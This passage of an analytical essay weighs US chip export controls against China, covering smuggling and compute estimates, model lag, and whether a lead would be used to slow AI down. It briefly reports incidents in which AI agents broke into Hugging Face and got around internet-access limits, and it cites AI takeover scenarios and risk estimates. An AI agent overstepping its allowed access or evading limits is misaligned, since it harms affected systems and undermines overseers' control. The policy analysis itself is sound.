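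Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reached nearly the same figure for 2026 with a different method. AI chips need very fast memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it, so Epoch estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. It converted each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips came to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips came to 23 million, so Huawei's share was just under 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, it was no more than 6%.

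These studies compare what two companies make in a year. Chinese developers also use older, imported and smuggled chips, so estimates of each country's total computing power show a smaller gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American advantage at roughly ten to one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or seven to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% and all other countries except the United States 10%, which leaves about 75% for the United States, or five to one.

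Anthropic also wrote that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This figure is harder to check because Anthropic attributes it only to "one study" and does not say whether it includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. If it is based on roughly what RAND counted, stricter rules would preserve the present gap more than widen it.

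None of these ratios measures how much the controls achieved, since China might have fewer chips than the United States even without them. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together these figures imply a gap of about 6.4 to one. The difference in spending alone would produce a gap of four to one, so on these figures it matters more than the controls.

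American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, but McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies cannot buy enough chips to fill them. Nvidia's accounts give his view some support. Before the controls, the company earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, although that included chips for video games. But Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably struggle to match American budgets even if they could buy any chip. The controls probably explain a substantial part of the spending gap, but not all.

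### Chip sales compared with safety rules

Opponents of AI safety laws often warn that they would let China win the AI race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who favours safety regulation, compared the likely cost of safety rules with the effect of selling chips to China. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute.

The bills then under discussion would have made the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that the tests would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of what its next big model might cost to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and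 location verification, which checks that a chip is in a country where it is allowed to be. With that 2% added, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

For chip policy, Alexander used the Institute for Progress's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. If nobody smuggled chips, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten, and if the United States also sold China advanced chips in bulk, it would fall to about two. His earlier calculation compared total stocks and this one compares a single year's additions, so the results are not exactly comparable. The mismatch is far too small to matter, because one policy makes a 2% difference and the other divides the advantage by five.

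*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of this but disputes the 2%. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 people, or 2.5% of its staff, yet they slow the company by much more than 2.5%. Safety rules could similarly slow an AI company by adding people who have to approve each step. The rules might also put off some of the young researchers AI companies want to hire.

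The reply is probably right that Alexander's figure is too low, but regulation would have to waste four-fifths of American developers' compute to do as much damage as bulk chip sales. The objection is stronger if we measure the damage in time. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a law that delayed every American model by six months would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The bills he discussed would not have caused such a delay, though a government with the power to block unsafe models sometimes might. The reply does not dispute the chip-sales half of his comparison, and calls chip embargoes "probably good" even though they help Huawei.

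Alexander's lowest ratio describes what chip policy could do, not what it has done, since Chinese companies ordered few H200s.

### The gap in models

The usual way to measure China's lag is to take the score of the best Chinese model and find out when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

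Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, but this figure doesn't measure China's lag. China could be less than four months behind if, as Anthropic believes, Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, or further behind if some of the best open-weight models came from other countries.

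The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models partly on private problems, so that developers cannot train on them. A technology forum thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, attributes the eight-month figure to the Center's evaluation of a DeepSeek model in May 2026. One participant concluded that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and that the model did worse on unfamiliar problems. The participant also offered a less charitable reading, that an American agency had found American models to be best at tests only it could run. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but the eight-month estimate is close to the average on Epoch's index.

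Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 appears to contradict both. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes it as saying that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But this measures the gap in scores rather than time, and a 2.7% difference can take months to make up when models improve slowly on a test.

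*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points to the popularity of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This is good evidence that people find them useful and cheap, but it doesn't show that they are the most capable, because many users choose a cheaper model that is good enough for the job.

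McGuire expected the controls to hurt China more each year, as training a leading model took more and more chips. The measured lag does not show this yet. It was eight months in May 2026, close to the average since 2023 and well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028. The controls may have kept the lag from shrinking, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips.

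Those developers' own statements are useful evidence. DeepSeek's chief executive called the controls his greatest challenge, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and the company complained again of too little compute in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. These executives want to buy the chips, so they may exaggerate. But Chinese officials and state media often say that the controls are futile, so the executives had little political reason to say the opposite.

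### Why a large chip gap leaves a small model gap

A tenfold gap in chips should produce a lag of several months. McGuire reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result fourfold each year. If both are right, leading developers' effective compute grows about 17-fold each year, and a Chinese developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind.

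On the same assumptions, a lead of one year requires 17 times as much compute as the rival has, and a lead of two years requires about 280 times as much. Tighter export controls alone could hardly produce a gap as large as the second. Anthropic would answer that China's methods will fall behind too, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. So far there is little sign of that. Alexander thinks most improvements made in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. He also finds no good evidence that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones. They keep up partly because they use much the same methods.

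Chinese companies also benefit from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. The developer of a leading model has to pay for many failed experiments and for the data that teach the model to reason or write code. A competitor can instead train on the finished model's answers. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies do this to avoid building their own data pipelines. It also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" that the companies depend on. Anthropic sells one of the models that competitors copy, so it has a reason to emphasise the practice. Distillation still takes some compute, and it works better for catching up than for moving ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

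Chinese developers also use many chips that a count of chips in China leaves out. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. Chinese companies cannot legally import those chips, but until November they could often rent them abroad. In Mallaby's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. When Mallaby asked whether that totally negated the policy, McGuire agreed that it was a serious loophole, given how capable AI had become.

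Chips are needed to run AI models as well as to train them. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could still run about ten times as many of them. This matters to advocates of a US lead who worry about military and economic power, since a gap in chips could be decisive even when benchmarks show almost no gap between models. Mallaby, however, argues that when models are only three to six months apart, a country that adopts them faster may gain more than one that builds them first.

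### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China. Smugglers seem to have moved far more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, or roughly 10% of the training compute China acquired that year (CNAS 2025). The true share could have been from 1% to 40%.

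Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper combines two estimates, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer.

For the first estimate, the researchers added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that was in servers that employees of Supermicro, an American manufacturer, allegedly diverted. Most of the rest was chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. The researchers then allowed for undiscovered smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, and arrived at about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of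 chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both estimates rely heavily on journalists' reports and the detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route.

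Amodei had also argued that $10 billion of smuggling would be much harder to hide than $1 billion. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion of servers with about 141,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. At that price, Epoch's median estimate of all smuggled computing power would be worth about $12 billion. Investigators found some of the smuggling, but mostly after the chips had left.

Less is known about how much compute China rents. In the Institute for Progress projection that Singh cites, remote access grows from a quarter of China's AI compute at the end of 2026 to a third a year later. The November rule could reduce remote access if BIS enforces it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the amount as unknown. It also points out an oddity in the older rules, under which officials reportedly capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer but put no limit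 on renting stronger chips.

The US government also licensed nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. That would be enough for 12 customers at the reported cap per customer. If all the chips were H200s and all arrived, they would add about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

However, the licences only permit sales, so they are weak evidence of how many chips China received. On Mallaby's podcast, McGuire said he did not think any H200s had yet reached China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

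| Supply | H100-equivalents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch's estimate of chips that arrived |
| H20 chips sold legally before the April 2025 ban | About 220,000 | Epoch's estimate from sales |
| Licensed for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | Up to about 900,000, if all were H200s | Permission to sell; few known deliveries |
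| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch's forecast |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch's forecast |

The controls have so far done more to prevent a huge Chinese cluster than to keep China's total computing power small. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. The licensed chips alone would fall short of that, even if they all arrived. But Epoch's figures imply that China already had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it may have passed two million during 2026. That doesn't mean any Chinese developer could train such a model, because Amodei was describing the needs of one project, and many companies share China's chips, which they also need for serving customers. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to Epoch.

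### How many chips can anyone find?

A halt would depend on governments knowing where chips are and how they are used, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of chips for which they know this. Epoch's ownership figures suggest that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and that smuggled chips made up about 3%.

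Halt advocates need to know what chips are used for as well as who owns them, and no inspector checks what the five companies train. Even 3% of the world's chips is a lot when a small cluster can be dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and the smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would fill about 41,000 clusters of that size.

If Beijing joined a treaty, it could probably find many of these chips by questioning dealers and their customers. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and Epoch describes a busy market in which dealers advertised openly enough for reporters to contact dozens of them. American officials can do much less without Beijing's help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers and cloud companies have to identify their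 customers.

For halt advocates, then, it matters how Chinese companies get their chips as well as how many they get. Smugglers leave few records that an inspector could use. A licensed H200 goes to a named buyer, and the exporter must certify that the buyer screens its customers. A rented chip stays in a data centre whose operator knows who is paying for it. The November rule makes sellers collect some of those customer records, which should make more chips traceable, but it could also lead some Chinese companies to buy from smugglers instead.

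### Whether the controls built up China's chip industry

Critics say the controls will eventually backfire, because if China cannot buy American chips, it has to learn to make its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that this will weaken American leadership, and that selling China some chips would preserve it. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* adds that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips now design software and networks for Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek tailored its models to Huawei's chips (Feng, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models*).

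Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused. Epoch expects Huawei's production to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh, although other large Chinese companies still rely on Nvidia's software for most training. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

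It is less clear that the controls caused all this. Anthropic notes that Beijing had been investing heavily in chips for years before 2022, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. Alexander argues that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and developed its own version anyway. If so, selling China chips would give it computing power now without stopping Huawei later. Beijing's response to the H200 fits this view, since it passed up better chips to protect the market for Chinese ones.

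Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them will use fast memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and about 510,000 will use foreign memory from smugglers or from an old stockpile, which Epoch expects to run out that year. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese fast memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

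Much of this weakness comes from controls on goods other than finished chips. The United States gives Huawei more customers by refusing to sell AI chips to China, but it and its allies limit how many chips Huawei can supply by also refusing to sell memory and advanced chipmaking machines. The Institute for Progress argues that supply is what limits Huawei's sales, so American sales would take little business from it. This seems right for 2026, when Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, but that may change. Epoch expects China to make much more memory, shrinking Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips would then become the larger obstacle, and Epoch doubts that Huawei will overcome it before 2030.

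For lead advocates, Huawei is a minor problem as long as Nvidia grows faster. Halt advocates have more reason to worry, because they care about the number of chips made outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies control. Even at 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would add 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year, and nobody could monitor those chips without China's cooperation.

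## Whether a lead would be used to slow down

Lead advocates expect chip controls to provide extra time. That time makes AI safer only if the United States slows down, giving up some of its lead over China, and if the time gained is enough to make advanced AI safe. Halt advocates doubt that either condition will be met. This is the main factual dispute between the two groups, although someone who supports the controls only to contain the Chinese government can ignore it.

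### What a slowdown costs

Analysts usually measure a lead as the number of months a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. The lead shrinks by six months if the leader stops for six months, or runs at half speed for a year, while the follower continues at its usual speed.

| Lead at the start | After losing 6 months | After losing 12 months | After losing 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
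| 24 months | 18 months ahead (a quarter used) | 12 months ahead | Level |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead (half used) | Level | 12 months behind |
| 6 months | Level (all used) | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety, which is the situation in the top row. The measured lag of about seven months is much closer to the bottom row.

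The table assumes that China's speed stays the same whatever American companies do, which is probably wrong because Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another and meets less wind. Chinese companies can distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less.

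The article builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of that gap through distillation. The evidence for how much distillation helps is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, but the remaining lag is close to the one Epoch AI measures.

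How far ahead American companies would be after a six-month pause therefore depends on what happens to the half that China borrows. If Chinese companies kept it and carried on at full speed, they would finish the pause one month behind. If they lost the benefit of following completely, the pause would reduce a 13-month American lead to seven months. The result would probably be somewhere in between, since Chinese companies could keep copying the last models released before the pause.

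It also matters how the leader slows down, because withholding finished models would do more to protect the lead than to help alignment. If a company kept its new models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose six months of material. ChinaTalk expects the American lead to survive such a delay and perhaps to grow. But the company's own research would continue, and an uncontrolled model can do harm before anyone releases it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

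Cutting the compute used to develop new models would slow the research itself. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, and every doubling counts equally, each doubling adds a little over three months. American companies could then give up half the compute they use to develop new models and lose only about three months of their lead.

Better protection against copying might also create some room to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that held up, the lead could grow without any new chip controls. But Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards, which are weakest in programming, where customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes.

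### Whether the time would be enough

Max Tegmark thinks companies will build dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he described the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. By AGI he meant AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.

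He argued that most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things but does not determine what it would try to do. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. In the meantime, he would let companies develop "tool AI" (controllable systems for specific purposes) but hold AGI back until developers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers must. He thought beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

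Tegmark was arguing against a plan to scale up quickly, and he did not estimate how long alignment would take. Someone who favors building a lead could agree with him about racing and still think that a country that stopped for a year or two would solve alignment. Ruling that out requires believing that alignment will take longer than any lead could last.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Even if AI speeds up safety research, as the companies hope, he doubts that they are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, hoping for a deal such as his own group's plan or MIRI's draft treaty.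 He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. This fallback is close to the policy that advocates of preserving the American lead prefer.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how much time for safety work different political situations might allow. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a US government determined to protect a lead might allow one to three years, and a single company acting alone might have two to nine months. Greenblatt gives these periods for planning and does not claim that any of them is sufficient. Today's national lead of about seven months falls within his range for a single company.

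Amodei replies that an extra year would be much more useful now than it used to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from their failures. He thinks that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

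Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more general argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because the worst case is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. On this view, advocates need to show only that a longer lead is better than a shorter one, not that it is long enough to solve alignment.

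*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives an example with invented numbers. If companies go at full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that can do all programming to AI that beats the top human experts at nearly everything, and the chance that AI takes over is 75%. Strict risk limits on American companies lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Advocates of keeping a lead can fairly call that a large improvement, but anyone who thinks a treaty could reduce the risk further has good reason not to settle for a 40% chance of permanent disaster.

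### Why a leader might press on

Even if a pause would help, the leading country might not want one. AI has begun to speed up AI research (recursive self-improvement), so the leading country can lose much more by pausing than the table suggests. This argument is not in Tegmark's essay, but it strengthens his case.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research go five times as fast. If the leader keeps going, the follower reaches the same point seven months later, and by then the leader has made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old speed. If the leader first pauses for six months, the follower gets there only one month after the leader restarts, when the leader has made just five months' worth of progress by the same measure. The six-month pause therefore reduces the leader's progress by 30 months' worth.

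A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would find it hard to give up that advantage. Amodei's own hope that a temporary lead could become durable depends on the same mechanism. The example is too simple in one respect, because a follower with far fewer chips would probably gain less from automated research, so the leader would lose less of its lead by pausing.

The same acceleration makes a pause more useful, so the leader would be most tempted to press on when stopping would do the most good. AI Futures Project argues that extra time helps most late in the process, when going too fast is most dangerous and the available AI is capable enough to help with safety research.

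Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a race between two players. They vary the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece about the model, says a large advantage for the winner shrinks the room for a rational agreement the most. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The column says this ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips does not end it. Controls could still matter, since a wider gap gives the leader more time to wait for that change.

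### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

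This is the lead advocates' reasoning applied to a company. A developer can stop if it is comfortably ahead, but will otherwise carry on. The change supports their claim that a close race discourages caution. It also shows that a company may not keep a promise of restraint when it faces competition. A national lead would not have helped much, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

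In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask the government to slow anything down yet, or to use a lead over China to do so, so advocates of a US lead and advocates of a halt could both have signed.

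Incidents involving the companies' own models were the more immediate cause of the pauses that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents among its own models, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

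These episodes show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice without a law or treaty. But the companies stopped to fix failures, and neither was following a national plan to use part of a lead for safety research. Two weeks is also only about 7% of a seven-month lead. A company that stops to fix a broken safeguard might still refuse to stop for a year when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

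### Amodei's September essay

The Hugging Face attack made Amodei fear that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was also alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training.

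He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with an employee's access, to check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

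The part about China limits the second step. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects got ahead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and would also pose the military threat he had long warned about.

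Export controls are supposed to increase that allowance. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei repeats his earlier requests for tighter controls and better security, and thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* treats his call for the US to slow down while widening its lead as an unresolved tension. The two goals are compatible if the controls delay China by more than the slowdown delays the US.

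The timing is a more serious difficulty. Amodei expected the danger from rogue agents within a year, but a lead that grows over three to five years would arrive mostly after that. The current American lead is much shorter than the extra time he wants. In November he put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States slowed down alone, an extra year would use up even a 12-month lead, and two extra years would leave it at least a year behind. It could take that time without losing its lead only if China slowed down too, either because it had less to copy or because it agreed to.

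Amodei discusses several levels of agreement with China, which Kumari describes as ranging from bans on certain dangerous uses, to joint testing and a global standards body, to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI development would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. He wants any deal either to include strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not give either side a decisive military advantage. He models a speed limit on the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

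Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what the lead consists of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. A pause in training the largest models could then reduce American military power less than a count of months implies. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, he also warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke Beijing to disrupt American AI projects, and he adds that it might move against Taiwan. If so, the two-year lead that would allow a long pause might also make the pause harder to complete peacefully.

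### Trump's refusal and Anthropic's delay

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but President Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

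Advocates of a lead had hoped that being ahead would make leaders feel safe enough to slow down. Trump used the lead as a reason not to. Advocates can answer that seven months is too short a lead to reassure anyone, or that another president would decide differently, and nobody has been able to test either claim. But Trump's stated reason doesn't depend on the size of the lead. A president who believes that the winner takes everything would have much the same reason to press on with a two-year lead.

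China's response was no more encouraging. The state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The proposal combined a call for restraint with a call for tighter chip controls, so this reading was predictable.

Amodei went further on 30 November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to his plan, adds that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at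 detecting misuse. It now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait longer.

This is the closest any developer came in 2026 to the behaviour that lead advocates predict, since Anthropic chose to give up time before something went wrong. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some critics wanted more restraint. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but objected to Amodei's statement that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and that this encourages other companies to race too.

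Google did not wait for Anthropic and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If every American company had stopped for six weeks, the pause would have used about a fifth of a seven-month national lead. But as long as the others carry on, Anthropic's delay mostly makes it fall behind them. The United States keeps nearly all of its lead over China, and the world gains very little time.

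## Where the two rationales call for different next policies

Lead advocates and halt advocates can both support a rule that keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, but they want different policies to come next. The table lists six decisions that the US government faces. Scher and colleagues take a position on all six in their draft treaty. Anthropic leaves several open in *2028*, as the last column shows, though other lead advocates may have taken positions on some of them.

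| Decision | What keeping a lead calls for | What preparing a halt calls for | What Anthropic's paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal caps on compute at home | No cap, or a slowdown shorter than the lead | A cap that binds other countries too | Names no cap |
| Relaxing controls for an agreement | Offer something the US can take back | Offer chips in return for inspections | Names no control it would lift |
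| Tracking chips | Track exported chips | Track every large cluster and check what it computes | Wants more enforcement; names no tracking method |
| Sales to allies and other third countries | Sell widely to trusted buyers | Sell where inspectors can go | – |
| Chipmaking equipment and total output | Deny China the machines; make more chips | Control the machines; limit output everywhere | Does not discuss a limit on output |
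| When controls end | No fixed date | For sales to China, when it joins a treaty; for training limits, when superintelligence is safe to build | States no condition |

### Caps on compute at home

A halt requires a legal limit on American training runs. Someone who wants an American lead has good reason to oppose a strict limit, because American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei's proposals for mandatory safety tests and a coordinated slowdown would not cap the compute a company may use.

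Halt advocates do not think a cap in one country would achieve much either, because a Chinese company would soon catch up. The argument for combining a domestic halt with an export ban is that a country that stopped alone could make the stop last longer by withholding the chips that others need to overtake it.

The clearest attempt to do so is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains, and let communities reject new data centres. It would also ban exports of chips and servers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium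 Act* (2026), the export ban would stop a global race to be first to "build an AI that destroys the planet".

The ban depends on a country's laws, so being an American ally would not exempt it. Few countries, if any, have all the required laws, and the bill would probably cut off Britain and Japan along with China at first. China could regain access by passing comparable laws. This is nearly the reverse of the entente strategy, under which friendly democracies share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

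The bill would also disappoint halt advocates. Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres. Congress could end the construction freeze by passing American laws, whatever other countries were doing, but the export ban would remain for any country that had not passed its own. American companies could then expand again while many foreign rivals could not buy their chips. That would resemble the lead advocates' policy.

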